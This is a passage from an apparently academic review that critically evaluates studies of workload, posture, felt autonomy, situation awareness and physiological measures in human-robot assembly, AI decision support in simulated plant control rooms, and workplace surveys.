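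Weighting can also hide a problem. The person in the example gave frustration a weight of zero, so her weighted score would be 64.7 even if she had rated her frustration at 100. Even without weights, a total can conceal changes in opposite directions, as a combined job-control score can. If a robot takes over the lifting but needs constant watching, physical demand might fall by 30 points while mental demand rises by 30, leaving the plain average unchanged. It is better to report the six ratings separately.

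Even separate ratings are not fully independent, because people who find a task unpleasant tend to rate it higher on several scales at once. None of the scales measures control. The temporal demand scale covers how hurried the pace was but not who set it.

### Human lead and robot lead

An experiment by van Dijk, Baltrusch and colleagues (2023), *The effect of human autonomy and robot work pace on perceived workload*, included both of Karasek's remedies. They recruited 20 people (average age 39) from a manufacturing campus in Eindhoven and from their own research groups. Fourteen had jobs and six were students.

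Each participant filled one row of a board with six pink and brown tiles, and a two-armed robot filled the row opposite in matching colours. Before placing a tile, the participant had to count the T-shaped signs on its back and turn the tile so that the right number was at the top. A slight asymmetry stopped the tile from fitting if the count was wrong. Each participant completed ten boards in each of three conditions, and the researchers varied their order.

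| Condition | Who chose the next slot | Timing | Time per tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lead | Participant | The robot followed, and the participant never had to wait for it | 6.8 s |
| Fast robot lead | Robot | The robot worked one tile ahead, so the participant didn't have to wait | 7.5 s |
| Slow robot lead | Robot | The robot waited for each of the participant's tiles, so the participant waited briefly too | 8.5 s |

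The robot's arms moved at the same speed throughout, and only their start time differed. Each board had a fixed 90-second slot. Participants who finished early waited for the slot to end, so output was practically the same in all three conditions.

Participants rated all five workload factors lower under human lead than under fast robot lead. The evidence was strongest for cognitive demand (p < 0.001) and temporal demand (p = 0.007), and weaker for physical demand (p = 0.011), effort (p = 0.03) and frustration (p = 0.032). Compared with fast robot lead, slow robot lead significantly reduced only cognitive demand (p = 0.026) and temporal demand (p = 0.008). Participants thought they had performed about equally well in all conditions.

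The evidence on effort and frustration is weak. A strict correction for five tests would require p-values below 0.01, and only cognitive and temporal demand met that threshold in the comparison of human and robot lead. The result for physical demand also missed it, and is odd because participants handled the same number of similar tiles in every condition. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest that this rating simply changed along with the others.

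Autonomy may not explain the lower cognitive demand either. Under human lead, coloured marks on the board showed which tile went where, so participants could ignore the robot. Under robot lead, they had to watch it to learn the colour and position of their next tile. The researchers acknowledge that this extra attention may explain part of the difference. Workload might also have fallen if the robot had made all the choices but displayed its next three moves.

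Nobody asked the participants how much control they felt, and they may hardly have thought about who was leading. The experiment shows that giving people autonomy, along with everything that came with it here, lowered their workload, but it doesn't show that they felt more in control or that such a feeling made the work easier.

The results are consistent with Karasek's model, as van Dijk and colleagues say, but they test it only weakly. The model treats demands as a cause of strain, while NASA-TLX mostly measures perceived demands. The study also tested the human-lead condition at only one pace, so it could not show whether control matters more when the pace is high. Each condition lasted about 15 minutes, whereas Karasek was concerned with jobs that people do for years.

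### When workers set the pace

Other experiments suggest that people feel less stress when they can control a robot's speed. *Understanding Workers' Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration*, a systematic review, describes a study by Gualtieri and colleagues in which stress fell when operators could change the speed of a cobot. Messeri and colleagues found that stress was highest when the robot's pace was set only to make people more productive. The review also covers experiments in which faster arm movements raised bodily signs of stress. Workers can still have to supply the next part too soon when the arm moves slowly, so movement speed and work pace need to be set and tested separately.

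*Socially interactive industrial robots* describes an assembly task in which the robot needed about 50 seconds for its share at the highest speed that safety rules allow, while the worker needed about half that. The researchers expected waiting for the slower robot to cause boredom and frustration, as in what Karasek calls a passive job.

How people use control over the pace depends on their goals. In *Operators and their human–robot interdependencies*, Wolffgramm, Corporaal and Groen (2025) had 40 Dutch students act as operators at a company that makes customised keyboards. The students had to hand in each 40-key keyboard without errors within seven and a half minutes. They assembled five keyboards by hand and then five more with a cobot, which could fetch keyboards, scan barcodes, collect keys and inspect the result. They drew cards to determine which of three workstations they would use,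 each with a different amount of control. After each session, they rated their autonomy over scheduling, decisions and methods using the Work Design Questionnaire.

| What the student could change | Students | Keyboards finished faster than by hand | Autonomy ratings, compared with working by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the cobot | 15 | 16 of 75 | All three kinds much lower |
| Also its speed and its share of the tasks | 13 | 28 of 64 | Scheduling and methods lower for most, decisions higher |
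| Also its programs | 12 | 21 of 59 | Lower for many, with large differences between people |

Giving students more latitude did not reliably make them feel more autonomous. Even at the third workstation, where they could rewrite the cobot's programs, many felt less autonomous than they had when working by hand. One reason may be that they still had to wait for the cobot to collect the keys. Another may be time pressure. Six of the twelve said they had deliberately left the programs alone for lack of time, so the option to rewrite them added little to their actual control. The ratings come from only nine or ten students per workstation, though, because the researchers discarded questionnaires from people who had failed an attention check.

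Most of the students who could change the cobot's speed raised it (12 of 13 at the second workstation and 9 of 12 at the third), and some then had to hurry to keep up. Wolffgramm and colleagues conclude that the students used their freedom mainly to save time and made their own work more demanding. In Karasek's terms, they used control to raise demands. Participants in the tile experiment had no reason to do this, because finishing a board early only meant a longer wait. A plant that gives operators a speed control and a production bonus may get a result more like the students' than the tile participants'.

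### Measuring posture with RULA

Lynn McAtamney and Nigel Corlett published the Rapid Upper Limb Assessment (RULA) in 1993 to estimate the risk of muscle and joint disorders from working postures. An observer, or software that analyses video, first scores the angles of the upper arm, lower arm and wrist. A table turns them into one score for the arm. The neck, trunk and legs get a second score in the same way. The observer raises either score if the posture is static or repetitive or the load is heavy, and a final table combines the two. An arm score of 2 and a neck, trunk and leg score of 3, for example, give a final score of 3. The final score falls into one of four action levels:

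| Final score | Action level | What the employer should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 | Accept the posture, unless people hold or repeat it for long periods |
| 3–4 | 2 | Investigate further; changes may be necessary |
| 5–6 | 3 | Investigate and make changes soon |
| 7 | 4 | Investigate and make changes immediately |

Pantano, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of task decision autonomy on physical ergonomics and robot performances*, tested whether people who arrange their own workplace choose a comfortable posture. They used a task taken from industry, stacking fragile parts and insulating layers before they go into a furnace. In both conditions, the robot moved the parts and layers, and the participant placed spacers and removed sheets of paper. In one condition, the researchers decided where the parts lay on the table. In the other, the participant laid them out, and the robot found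 them with a camera.

Sixteen people completed the task correctly in both conditions. Software estimated their joint angles from two cameras and calculated a RULA score for each video frame. After each round, they rated two statements from the Work Design Questionnaire, with "the job" changed to "the system". One was "The system provides me with significant autonomy in making decisions". The table gives the averages.

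| | Fixed layout first: fixed, own | Own layout first: fixed, own |
|---|---|---|
| Felt autonomy | 2.75, 3.50 | 3.91, 4.41 |
| RULA score | 5.57, 5.69 | 5.83, 5.92 |
| Completion time (seconds) | 129, 124 | 118, 128 |

In both groups, people felt significantly more autonomous with their own layout. RULA scores and completion times did not differ significantly between the layouts. Both groups were faster in their second round, probably because they had practised.

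The autonomy ratings are meaningful only when compared within a group. People who had started with their own layout gave the fixed one an autonomy rating of 3.91, while the other group gave its own layout 3.50. In a single survey, the people without a choice would have appeared to have more autonomy. The groups were small, so the difference may be due to chance, but it is a good reason to measure the same operators before and after a change.

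Pantano and colleagues predicted better postures with the self-chosen layout but rejected that hypothesis. They describe the risk as medium, but average scores between 5 and 6 are in the range where changes are needed soon under RULA, so neither layout was good. One participant reported putting the parts near the robot to be faster, even though this meant a bad position. Nobody had told the participants what to aim for. The researchers sensibly recommend letting operators choose and giving them some guidelines.

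The article also reports that people stood significantly farther from the robot with their own layout, at an average of 277 centimetres compared with 275. The standard deviations were about 46 centimetres. Such a small difference could hardly be significant among 16 people, so the test probably treated every video frame as a separate observation. The result doesn't show that people behaved differently around the robot.

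### Deciding who does what

Participants in the stacking experiment could not change which tasks they were assigned. In *Human–robot interaction*, Tausch, Peifer and colleagues (2022) had 87 people manufacture goods with a robot and varied who divided the tasks. Either a support system divided them, the system proposed a division that the person could revise, or the person divided them alone. People who divided the tasks themselves reported more autonomy and more control over the process, but also more mental effort. When the system was involved, people who trusted it were more satisfied.

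*Adaptive Task Sharing* (Schmidbauer, 2022) contrasts a fixed division of labour, which planners usually optimise for time or cost, with a range of divisions from which the worker chooses. A worker might pick one for variety, to learn something or to rest a sore shoulder. *Learning task sharing in human-robot interaction*, an award nomination from EAPRIL, an association for research on workplace learning, describes a test in which 25 workers reported higher perceived control and competence when they could decide on the division themselves. This is some of the most direct evidence on felt control in assembly, and it comes from workers, but the nomination is brief and presents the project at its best.

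Newer systems let people give a robot instructions in ordinary language. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning*, Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026) had 14 students and staff at an Italian research institute assemble two figures from 14 flat pieces. In one condition, participants moved whichever pieces they liked and told the robot what they wanted, for example "Work on the man, I work on the tree". In the other, a screen assigned pieces to the person and the robot at the same time, and participants could move only their own.

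The robot scored each piece by multiplying several factors and chose the piece with the lowest score above zero. A language model set one factor from the person's request: 0.01 for pieces the robot should move, 100 for pieces the person wanted, and 1 for the rest. Another factor, between 0 and 1, was higher for pieces closer to the person's hand. A piece right beside the hand that the person had asked the robot to move would score 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, while a piece farther away that nobody had mentioned might score 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, so the robot would take the requested piece. A score of zero ruled a piece out, for instance because another piece had to go first. The person's requests therefore had a large effect, but only within the limits of the task and only when the robot next chose a piece.

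Participants felt much less forced to perform specific actions when they could choose their pieces than when pieces were assigned. They also agreed more with "I enjoyed influencing how roles were assigned", but that comparison is close to meaningless because they had no such influence in the assigned condition. Frustration was the only NASA-TLX rating that differed significantly, and it was lower with free choice. Participants also finished faster with free choice, although they moved 8.7 pieces on average instead of 7. Twelve of the 14 preferred to choose. One preferred the assigned pieces because the robot seemed to be following a strategy, and said "I trusted it".

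Participants who could choose also commanded the robot, so the results don't show which of the two mattered. An experimenter also had to tell the system which pieces these participants had moved. In a separate demonstration, the software detected the moves itself, and when the user put a piece in the wrong place, the robot moved it without being asked. This is helpful in a puzzle, but an operator with a good reason for an unusual placement would lose control at that moment.

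Even fewer studies measure self-efficacy as an outcome. *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (2025), in which a robot handed people the pieces of a birdhouse, used a scale of self-efficacy with robots, but only before the session. The scores therefore cannot show how working with the robot affected participants' confidence.

### Workload, posture and the feeling of control

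If workload scores could stand in for felt control, the two should change together consistently. Two experiments outside assembly measured both. In *SHRIMP* (2026), people gave a robot household tasks such as cleaning a table, and some versions let them see or edit its plan. In *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025), a person and a robot shared a physical task in which one controlled position and the other force, or one controlled both.

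| Experiment | What people could decide | Felt autonomy or control | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Dijk and colleagues | When to start and in what order | Not measured | Lower on all five factors |
| Tausch and colleagues | Who does which task | Higher | Higher mental effort |
| Merlo and colleagues | Which pieces to move, and what the robot should do | Felt less forced | Lower frustration, otherwise no significant difference |
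| *SHRIMP* | Changes to the robot's plan | Higher than without a plan | Higher than when people could only see the plan |
| *Fitts' List Revisited* | Position and force | Much higher (median 20.5, compared with 4.5 when the robot did both) | No significant difference in mental demand |

When people had more say, their workload was lower in some experiments, higher in others and unchanged in others. These results are compatible because making decisions takes effort, but so does watching a machine to find out what it has decided. Choosing the next slot for a tile is easy and means people don't have to watch the machine, whereas dividing up a whole job or editing a plan adds work. A fall in workload after a plant installs an AI scheduler could therefore mean that operators have more control, or that the scheduler has taken over their decisions.

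Posture scores are an even less direct measure of felt autonomy. A worker with no say in the work can still have good posture, and in the stacking experiment, felt autonomy rose while RULA scores barely changed.

Both instruments give some information about whether conditions allow an operator to exercise control. If operators who must approve an AI system's commands rate temporal demand at 80, they may not have time to check them, and someone should measure how many seconds they get. If reaching the stop button puts them in a posture that scores 7, the button is in the wrong place. Such scores are reasons to inspect the workplace regardless of whether operators say they feel in control. Researchers have to ask operators to find out whether they feel in control. Adding the two autonomy statements from the stacking experiment after each condition of the tile experiment would have required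 only six more ratings from each participant.

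## Situation awareness and bodily signals in simulated control rooms

An assembly worker does something every few seconds even when a robot leads, but a control-room operator may go hours without touching anything, which leaves her few actions of her own to rate. Researchers can use a simulator to test what she knows about the plant and record signals from her eyes, heart and skin while she watches it.

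### The out-of-the-loop problem

An operator who only monitors a process tends to lose track of it and to take over badly when the automation fails, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Suppose a valve feeding a tank is slowly clogging. The controller compensates by opening it further, so the level stays steady for hours. Once the valve is fully open, the level starts to fall and an alarm sounds. An operator controlling the valve by hand would have noticed that she had to keep opening it, but one who only watched the level now has to work out quickly what is wrong and what the controller has already tried.

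People are poor at watching for rare events over long periods, and they take in less about decisions they didn't make. Automated systems also often don't show what they are doing. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with an expert system that then failed. Those who had relied on it fully had been less aware of the situation than people working by hand, and lower awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure.

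The operator in the valve example still has what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, because she can switch to manual whenever she likes, but she has lost what they call epistemic access. She may not notice the loss, so researchers test situation awareness separately.

### SAGAT, SPAM and SART

Endsley's model divides situation awareness into three levels. For example, in a plant where nitrogen keeps a methanol tank under pressure, an operator first notices that the pressure is falling, then understands that the nitrogen supply has failed, and finally predicts that air will enter the tank and form a flammable mixture. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) introduces this model to people who test new systems and notes that they have no single standard way to measure awareness.

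Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). A researcher freezes the simulation at moments the operator cannot predict and blanks the screens. The operator answers questions such as "Is the tank pressure rising or falling?" and "Which alarm will sound next?", and the researcher checks the answers against the simulator. The score is the percentage of correct answers. One objection is that SAGAT relies on memory, although an operator who knows where to find the pressure on her screen may not need to remember it.

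The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulation running and the screens visible. The operator signals that she is ready for a question, and the researcher measures how long she takes to answer. A fast, correct answer suggests that she knew the information or knew where to look for it. But the questions compete with the work, and they may draw her attention to something she had missed.

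The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) relies on the operator's own judgement. In the full version, she rates ten aspects of the situation, usually from 1 to 7. Three concern the demands on her attention, four the attention she could supply, and three how well she understood what was going on. The score is:

SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

SART partly measures workload, because its score rises when demand falls. With sums of 15 for understanding, 12 for demand and 20 for supply, the score is 15 − (12 − 20) = 23. If an AI system makes the situation calmer and demand falls to 6, the score rises to 29, although the operator understands no more than before.

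Employers care about situation awareness mainly because it should help people perform. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and performance, so some operators may know exactly what is happening and still handle it badly.

The choice between SAGAT and SPAM is more contentious. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, Endsley (2021, published online in 2019) used 243 studies to compare how sensitive the two measures were and how well they predicted performance. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, objected that the analysis scored and selected results by statistical significance, which inflates the apparent link with performance.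 In a study of 20 people, for example, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.3, every significant positive result from a study of that size overestimates it.

AI makes all of these measurements harder because an operator has to know both what the plant is doing and what the AI system is doing to it. According to *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, teams of people and AI systems will need more complex models of awareness than individual operators do.

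### When people rate their own awareness

Another meta-analysis by Endsley, published in 2020, found that self-rated awareness correlated poorly with tested awareness in the same people. This is to be expected, since an operator who missed a drop in pressure has no reason to give herself a low rating. People also usually rate themselves after the task, when they have forgotten some of it and know how it turned out.

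The same gap may well exist for control. Knowing the outcome also distorts ratings of control, as Oishi and colleagues found with their "Success" message. An operator who doesn't know that the AI system has stopped accepting her settings can't report this, just as she can't report an alarm she overlooked. But the evidence on awareness doesn't prove that the gap exists for control, because operators sometimes use the stop button or the manual mode and may therefore get more feedback about their control than about what they have missed.

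A researcher could use a simulator to test what operators know about their control. She could freeze the simulation and ask, "If you switched to manual now, which valves could you move, and how soon would the pressure respond?" She could then restart it, have the operator switch to manual, and compare the result with the answer. She would also need to ask operators how much control they feel they have, since this test would only measure what they know.

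### Gaze, pupils, heart and skin

Bodily signals are attractive because researchers can record them without questioning or interrupting operators. They can also show changes from second to second, which a questionnaire at the end of a shift cannot. But each signal can change for several reasons.

| Signal | What changes it |
|---|---|
| Fixations (where and how long the eyes rest) | The layout of the screen, the task, interest, confusion |
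| Pupil size | Light, mental effort, emotional arousal |
| Heart-rate variability | Breathing, posture, physical effort, stress, age |
| Skin conductance | Sweating, and therefore arousal, heat and movement |

Heart-rate variability is the variation in the time between heartbeats, and it often falls under stress or mental effort. One common index is the root mean square of successive differences. If the intervals between beats are 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds, they differ by 50, 60 and 50, and the index is:

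√((50² + 60² + 50²) / 3) ≈ 54 ms

A person with intervals of 815, 825, 815 and 825 milliseconds has the same average heart rate, about 73 beats per minute, but an index of only 10, so this difference is not visible in studies that report only heart rate.

None of these signals is enough to show whether an operator feels in control. An operator may sweat because she has lost control of a reactor, because she is working hard to keep control of it, or because the room is hot. Suppose operators feel out of control in 10 of every 100 periods, and skin conductance rises in 80% of those periods and 40% of the others. It would rise in 8 periods with the feeling and 36 without it. Anyone who took a rise as a sign that the operator felt out of control would be right in only 8 of 44 cases, or 18%.

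Eye-tracking glasses can show that an operator looked at the AI system's recommendation for four seconds, but not whether she considered rejecting it or believed she was allowed to.

In *Advanced workstations and collaborative robots*, Pluchino, Pernice and colleagues (2023) recorded several of these signals together with ratings. They recruited 15 industrial workers aged 50 or over and analysed data from 11, because the recordings from the other four were poor. Each worker assembled a product with a cobot four times. In another condition, they did the same while counting down aloud from 800 in sevens, which divided their attention.

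| Measure | Assembly only | Assembly and counting |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly errors | 0.81 | 5.64 |
| Time (seconds) | 807 | 967 |
| Mental demand (median, 5–100) | 45 | 100 |
| Perceived external control (1–7) | 6.00 | 5.55 |
| Blinks per minute | 14.9 | 23.3 |
| Fixation duration (ms) | 142 | 139 |
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 101 | 100 |

The workers made about seven times as many errors, but their ratings of their own performance, frustration and control did not change significantly. Pluchino and colleagues suggest that the workers may not have realised how much worse they were doing. With only 11 people, the study could easily have missed a real drop in felt control, and the average did fall by almost half a point. The three control items come from a technology acceptance questionnaire, and Pluchino and colleagues interpret them as covering the skills to use the system as well as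 control over it. Even so, a supervisor relying on these ratings would have had little warning of the errors.

The bodily signals were not much better at distinguishing the two conditions. Heart rate was higher during both tasks than at rest (78 beats per minute), as expected during physical work, but counting made no difference to it. Only blinking differed between the conditions. However, the workers spoke in only one condition, and people tend to blink more when they talk, so the extra blinks may not reflect mental load.

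Pluchino and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict errors from eye movements. It accounted for about 61% of the variation in errors, but it had nine predictors and only 22 observations, two from each worker, and they had already removed the measures that didn't help. Models like this usually predict much less well for new people. None of the bodily measures individually predicted how mentally demanding the workers found the task.

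Some researchers hope to infer situation awareness from bodily signals, as in *Predicting Situation Awareness From Physiological Signals* (Smith, Endsley and Clark, 2026). Even a perfect prediction would measure what an operator knows, not how much control she feels she has.

### An AI adviser in a simulated chemical plant

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that combined almost all of these measures. The researchers, from the Politecnico di Torino, Technological University Dublin and their partners, simulated the control room of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The 47 participants were chemical engineering graduate students with some knowledge of process control.

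Each participant dealt with three faults, in sessions of 15 to 18 minutes. In the first, the automatic pressure control of the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen source failed. The backup started slowly, so the participant had to slow the pump in the meantime. No one in the control room could repair the third fault, which was in the heat recovery section. While a field operator worked on it, the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating and deal with a flood of alarms.

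Both groups had an alarm list and written procedures on screen. One group also had a box with suggestions from an AI system, which had two main parts. The first is a dynamic influence diagram, a model of the plant's probabilities over time that the researchers built from expert knowledge. It estimates which fault is likely and which action has the highest expected utility. For example, suppose that the main nitrogen source has failed with a probability of 0.8, and that switching to the backup is worth 100 points if it has and 10 if it hasn't. The expected utility of switching is then:

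0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 82

The second part, which Abbas and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in the simulator), calculates the exact setting for a valve or cooler. The operator sees this value only if it lies within the range that the influence diagram supports. Otherwise, she sees only the range.

The suggestion box showed the likely cause, sometimes before any alarm sounded, and listed the steps to take. It blinked when the advice changed. Participants acknowledged a suggestion and then carried it out themselves, so they worked at the level that Berberian and colleagues call automatic decision. They could always ignore the AI system, and some did.

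### Where the measures disagreed

The table summarises how the group with AI advice differed from the group without it.

| Measure | With AI advice | Possible interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Times to first action, last action and recovery | Shorter | Better performance |
| Final state of the plant | About the same | No benefit |
| Alarms, and plant diagrams opened | Fewer | Earlier intervention, or less checking |
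| NASA-TLX workload | Lower | An easier task |
| SART and SPAM scores | Lower | Less awareness |
| Pulse rate and pupil size | Lower | Less effort or arousal |
| Skin conductance and temperature | Higher | More arousal |
| Fixations | Longer | Careful processing, interest or confusion |

People with AI advice were faster and followed the procedures more accurately, but they were about as likely as people without it to have a shutdown, an overheated reactor or air in the tank. Abbas and colleagues also report better "overall performance", but they define it by recovery time after the alarm, so it isn't a separate result.

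Abbas and colleagues report contradictory results on situation awareness. They write in the abstract and conclusion that it increased with AI advice, but in the results and discussion that it decreased. A decrease would fit the out-of-the-loop problem, because people who follow a list of steps have less reason to look around the plant. Participants with AI advice did open fewer diagrams and, according to the gaze data, concentrated on the suggestions.

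However, the awareness scores do not establish whether participants with AI advice knew less about the plant. The formula that Abbas and colleagues print for SART is demand minus supply, without the separate ratings of understanding. This may be a misprint, but if they calculated the scores that way, a lower score would be better, because it would mean that participants had more attention to spare. They describe their version of SPAM as a think-aloud method and average it over monitoring, planning and intervention, whereas the usual version measures how quickly people answer factual questions.

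*Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that when people operated unmanned vehicles during an inspection, their awareness fell by about 20% as their workload rose. In the chemical plant, workload fell, and awareness may have fallen with it. Both results are plausible, because people can lose awareness when they have too much to do or when they leave the thinking to a machine. An employer therefore cannot treat a low workload score as a sign that operators know what is happening in the process.

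The bodily signals also conflict. People with AI advice had a lower heart rate and smaller pupils, which suggest that they were calmer, but also higher skin conductance and temperature, which suggest that they were more aroused. Abbas and colleagues explain this as a particular pattern in the nervous system, which is possible, but they had not predicted it. In their conclusion, they mention only the lower heart rate, as a sign of less stress, although skin conductance alone could have suggested more stress.

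Many of these differences may be due to chance. Abbas and colleagues show the group averages in charts without reporting which differences were statistically significant. They use t-tests with a strict threshold of 0.0019 to select correlations, but a t-test that compares two groups cannot show whether two measures are correlated. They also report group sizes of 23 and 25, which add up to 48 people instead of 47.

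During the third fault, participants' control was limited in a way that none of the questionnaires covered. The AI system's recommended cooling setting kept rising and falling, and participants had to follow it while alarms were coming in. Their accuracy fell and their workload rose. They could still follow or refuse any suggestion, but they often couldn't follow it fast enough for that freedom to matter much. Abbas and colleagues propose either fully automating such cases or leaving them to manual control.

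They also want the AI system to recognise when an operator is about to fail. They used the process data, alarms and operators' actions to train a hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved state from a sequence of observations. With the third fault, the model identified failures with 95.8% accuracy, often well in advance. They do not describe testing it on people whose data was not used to build it, so the figure may be too high. They propose that the AI system could offer to take over when the model predicts failure, so an operator would probably want to know about the model.

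Participants answered questions about whether they trusted the AI system, understood it, found it helpful and thought its suggestions needed checking. None of the listed questions was about control or self-efficacy. Participants with AI advice may have felt more in control because they recovered faster, or less because they were carrying out a plan they hadn't made. Trust ratings can't substitute for a measure of perceived control. One participant ignored the AI system's advice, failed, and trusted the system more than a participant who had followed its advice did. Abbas and colleagues suspect that the participant who ignored the advice thought it would have worked.

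### Other studies of decision support

Abbas and colleagues also describe earlier work on nuclear plants. In 2012, Hsieh and colleagues had 32 graduate students identify the right procedure for abnormal events. With a decision support system, the students made 25% fewer errors, decided 25% faster and reported less mental workload. In 2022, Kang and Lee tested a system for the first response to an emergency that cut the number of operator tasks by 95%. This also leaves operators with very little to do before they have to take over, which is how they lose track of the plant's state.

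There is less evidence from production lines. In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* (Apak, 2026), three experienced press operators at a car manufacturer used a simulated control panel. They handled four faults with an AI system that showed only warnings and error codes, and four with one that also showed causes, confidence and suggested actions. Apak reports that the operators' trust was steadier and their effort lower with the second system.

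Three people are too few for any general conclusion, as Apak acknowledges, and the paper describes the findings in words without giving the scores. The operators saw the same faults in both conditions, so they may have recognised them the second time. Apak also reports better situation awareness with explanations, but lists only response time, accuracy, workload and trust as measures. Apak adds in the abstract that people respond less well to unusual situations as automation increases, but the experiment varied only the explanations, so it cannot show whether this is true.

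Rahman, Billah and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centered AI Task Management System for Cognitive Load Reduction*, tested an AI assistant that helps plant managers create tasks, estimate budgets and read technical drawings. Ten people, mostly supervisors, completed 93% of their tasks and rated mental demand at 1.8 out of 10. They said the assistant took less mental effort than their previous tools, but they were comparing from memory, because nobody did the same tasks without it. The tasks took 2.4 minutes on average and may have been easy.

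Participants also rated their performance at 9.8 out of 10, which Rahman and colleagues interpret as strong confidence. They presumably reversed the NASA-TLX performance scale, on which a high rating normally means failure. But confidence in having finished a short planning task is weak evidence that a supervisor could correct the AI system when it gets a budget wrong.

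## Surveys and field studies at work

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a few hours at most and did not affect the participants' real jobs. Surveys and field studies cover people who have worked with a machine for months or years, with a supervisor, targets and colleagues. Researchers need to question operators repeatedly over that time, because one who enjoys a new scheduling system in a one-hour trial may be tired of it months later.

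Most surveys, however, are weak evidence about causes. Suppose operators with an AI adviser report less control than operators without one. The adviser may have taken decisions away from them, or the company may have installed it where operators already had few decisions to make. Some of the people who disliked it most may have left before the survey. Surveys also rarely measure actual control, because an interviewer cannot, for example, test a stop button over the telephone.

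### Workers who expect a robot

The developers of the Attitudes toward Cooperative Industrial Robots Questionnaire (ACIR-Q) surveyed German manufacturing workers, most of whom had never worked with a robot. They collected paper questionnaires from 201 production and warehouse workers at four companies in Bavaria that planned to introduce mobile robots with an arm within a few years. They also used an online panel, in which 355 of the 1,041 people who started the questionnaire finished it, passed the attention checks and took at least eight minutes.

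Seven items measured perceived competence, such as "I am easily able to operate a new robot". Another seven measured perceived control, including a reverse-scored item that describes robots as "little controllable technologies". Workers' scores for competence and for control each correlated moderately with more favourable attitudes to the robots. General self-efficacy was almost unrelated to attitudes.

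This seems to support Bandura's preference for specific measures, but part of the difference may come from the wording. A worker who agrees with the attitude item that a new robot gives her "an uneasy feeling" will probably also agree that robots are hard to control. The general self-efficacy items don't mention robots, so her unease is less likely to affect her answers to them.

The Bavarian workers' answers about perceived control were predictions. Their companies had told them about plans to introduce mobile robots, but none had arrived, so the answers could not reflect what a robot's controls did or how it responded. The survey ended before anyone could check whether the predictions were right.

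The developers recommend giving workers more ways to interact with a robot, so that they feel more in control and like it better. This may well work, but the survey cannot show it because the developers measured everything only once. People who already like robots may assume that they can control them. Workers who had used a robot at work had more positive attitudes (d = 0.28), but this could also be because people who dislike robots avoid such jobs.

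The finished ACIR-Q has 12 items in three parts: feelings and intentions, consequences for the task, and social consequences such as isolation or job loss. In the first analysis, items about autonomy and pressure formed a separate factor, but the developers dropped it because it explained only 3% of the variance. A plant that uses the questionnaire before installing a robot will therefore have to ask about control separately.

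### Taking instructions from technology

Trade unions and employers' organisations in Europe have agreed on a "human in control" principle for AI at work, which requires that people keep control over machines and AI. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* (Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues, 2022) reviews the psychology behind this principle and analyses a German survey, Digitalisation and Change in Employment (DiWaBe). But the paper defines "human in control" as a worker's autonomy over decisions, timing and methods. The survey also measured this kind of autonomy, known as job control, so its results don't show whether employees could control the technology itself.

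In 2019, interviewers telephoned more than 8,000 employees of about 2,000 companies. The response rate was 16%, and the researchers weighted the answers to make them more representative of the private sector. The analysis covers 6,153 people. Interviewers asked how often the technology "gives you instructions, e.g., about the next work step", from 1 (never) to 5 (always). The average answer was 2.28 for information technology and 2.24 for machines, a little above "rarely".

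The table shows how these answers related to other aspects of the job. A coefficient of −0.147 means employees who were one standard deviation above average on instructions tended to report about 0.15 standard deviations less influence over how they organised their work.

| Aspect of the job | Instructions from information technology | Instructions from machines |
|---|---|---|
| Organising one's own work | −0.147 | −0.055 |
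| Influencing working speed | −0.101 | −0.090 |
| Choosing how to approach a task | −0.125 | −0.068 |
| Influencing the amount of work | −0.058 | −0.058 |
| Repeating the same steps | 0.179 | 0.187 |
| Information overload | Not significant | 0.131 |
| Physical exhaustion | Not significant | 0.101 |
| Feeling drained | Not significant | 0.071 |

More instructions went with less job control in every row that measures it, but the relationships are weak. Even the largest coefficient, 0.187, would correspond to about 3.5% of the variation between employees if instructions were the only predictor.

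Niehaus and colleagues conclude that working conditions get worse when technology makes more decisions, but their survey can't establish this because it compares different employees at one time. Employees without a vocational qualification reported more instructions from information technology (2.57) than graduates did (2.11), and many of them presumably had less say over their work to begin with. Niehaus and colleagues acknowledge that employers don't assign people to workplaces at random.

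They also suggest that technology adds to supervisors' control instead of replacing it. This would matter to operators, who might have to meet requirements set by both the technology and a supervisor. But none of the reported regressions includes a measure of how closely supervisors control employees, so this remains a guess.

If instructions harm people by reducing job control, the difference in exhaustion is hard to explain, because instructions from information technology were also associated with less job control. Niehaus and colleagues think that people who work mainly with information technology may start with enough control that losing some doesn't harm them. Another possibility is that machine work is physically harder, whoever gives the instructions.

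A survey from 2019 also provides little evidence about present-day AI. Niehaus and colleagues note that the systems it covered were not purely AI-based, and a terminal that displayed the next order on a packing line would presumably have counted. The question also doesn't establish whether employees could refuse an instruction, so a machine setter who ignores half of the suggestions on the screen and a picker who must confirm every step could both have answered "always".

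Another problem with general surveys is that few respondents work with automated systems. In *Associations between digital and automated work and psychosocial outcomes*, which uses data from the Gutenberg Health Study in Germany, 81.9% of respondents often or always worked with digital information, but only 5.7% often or always had support from automated systems or robots. An average for "digital and automated work" in such a sample therefore mostly describes people who use ordinary computers.

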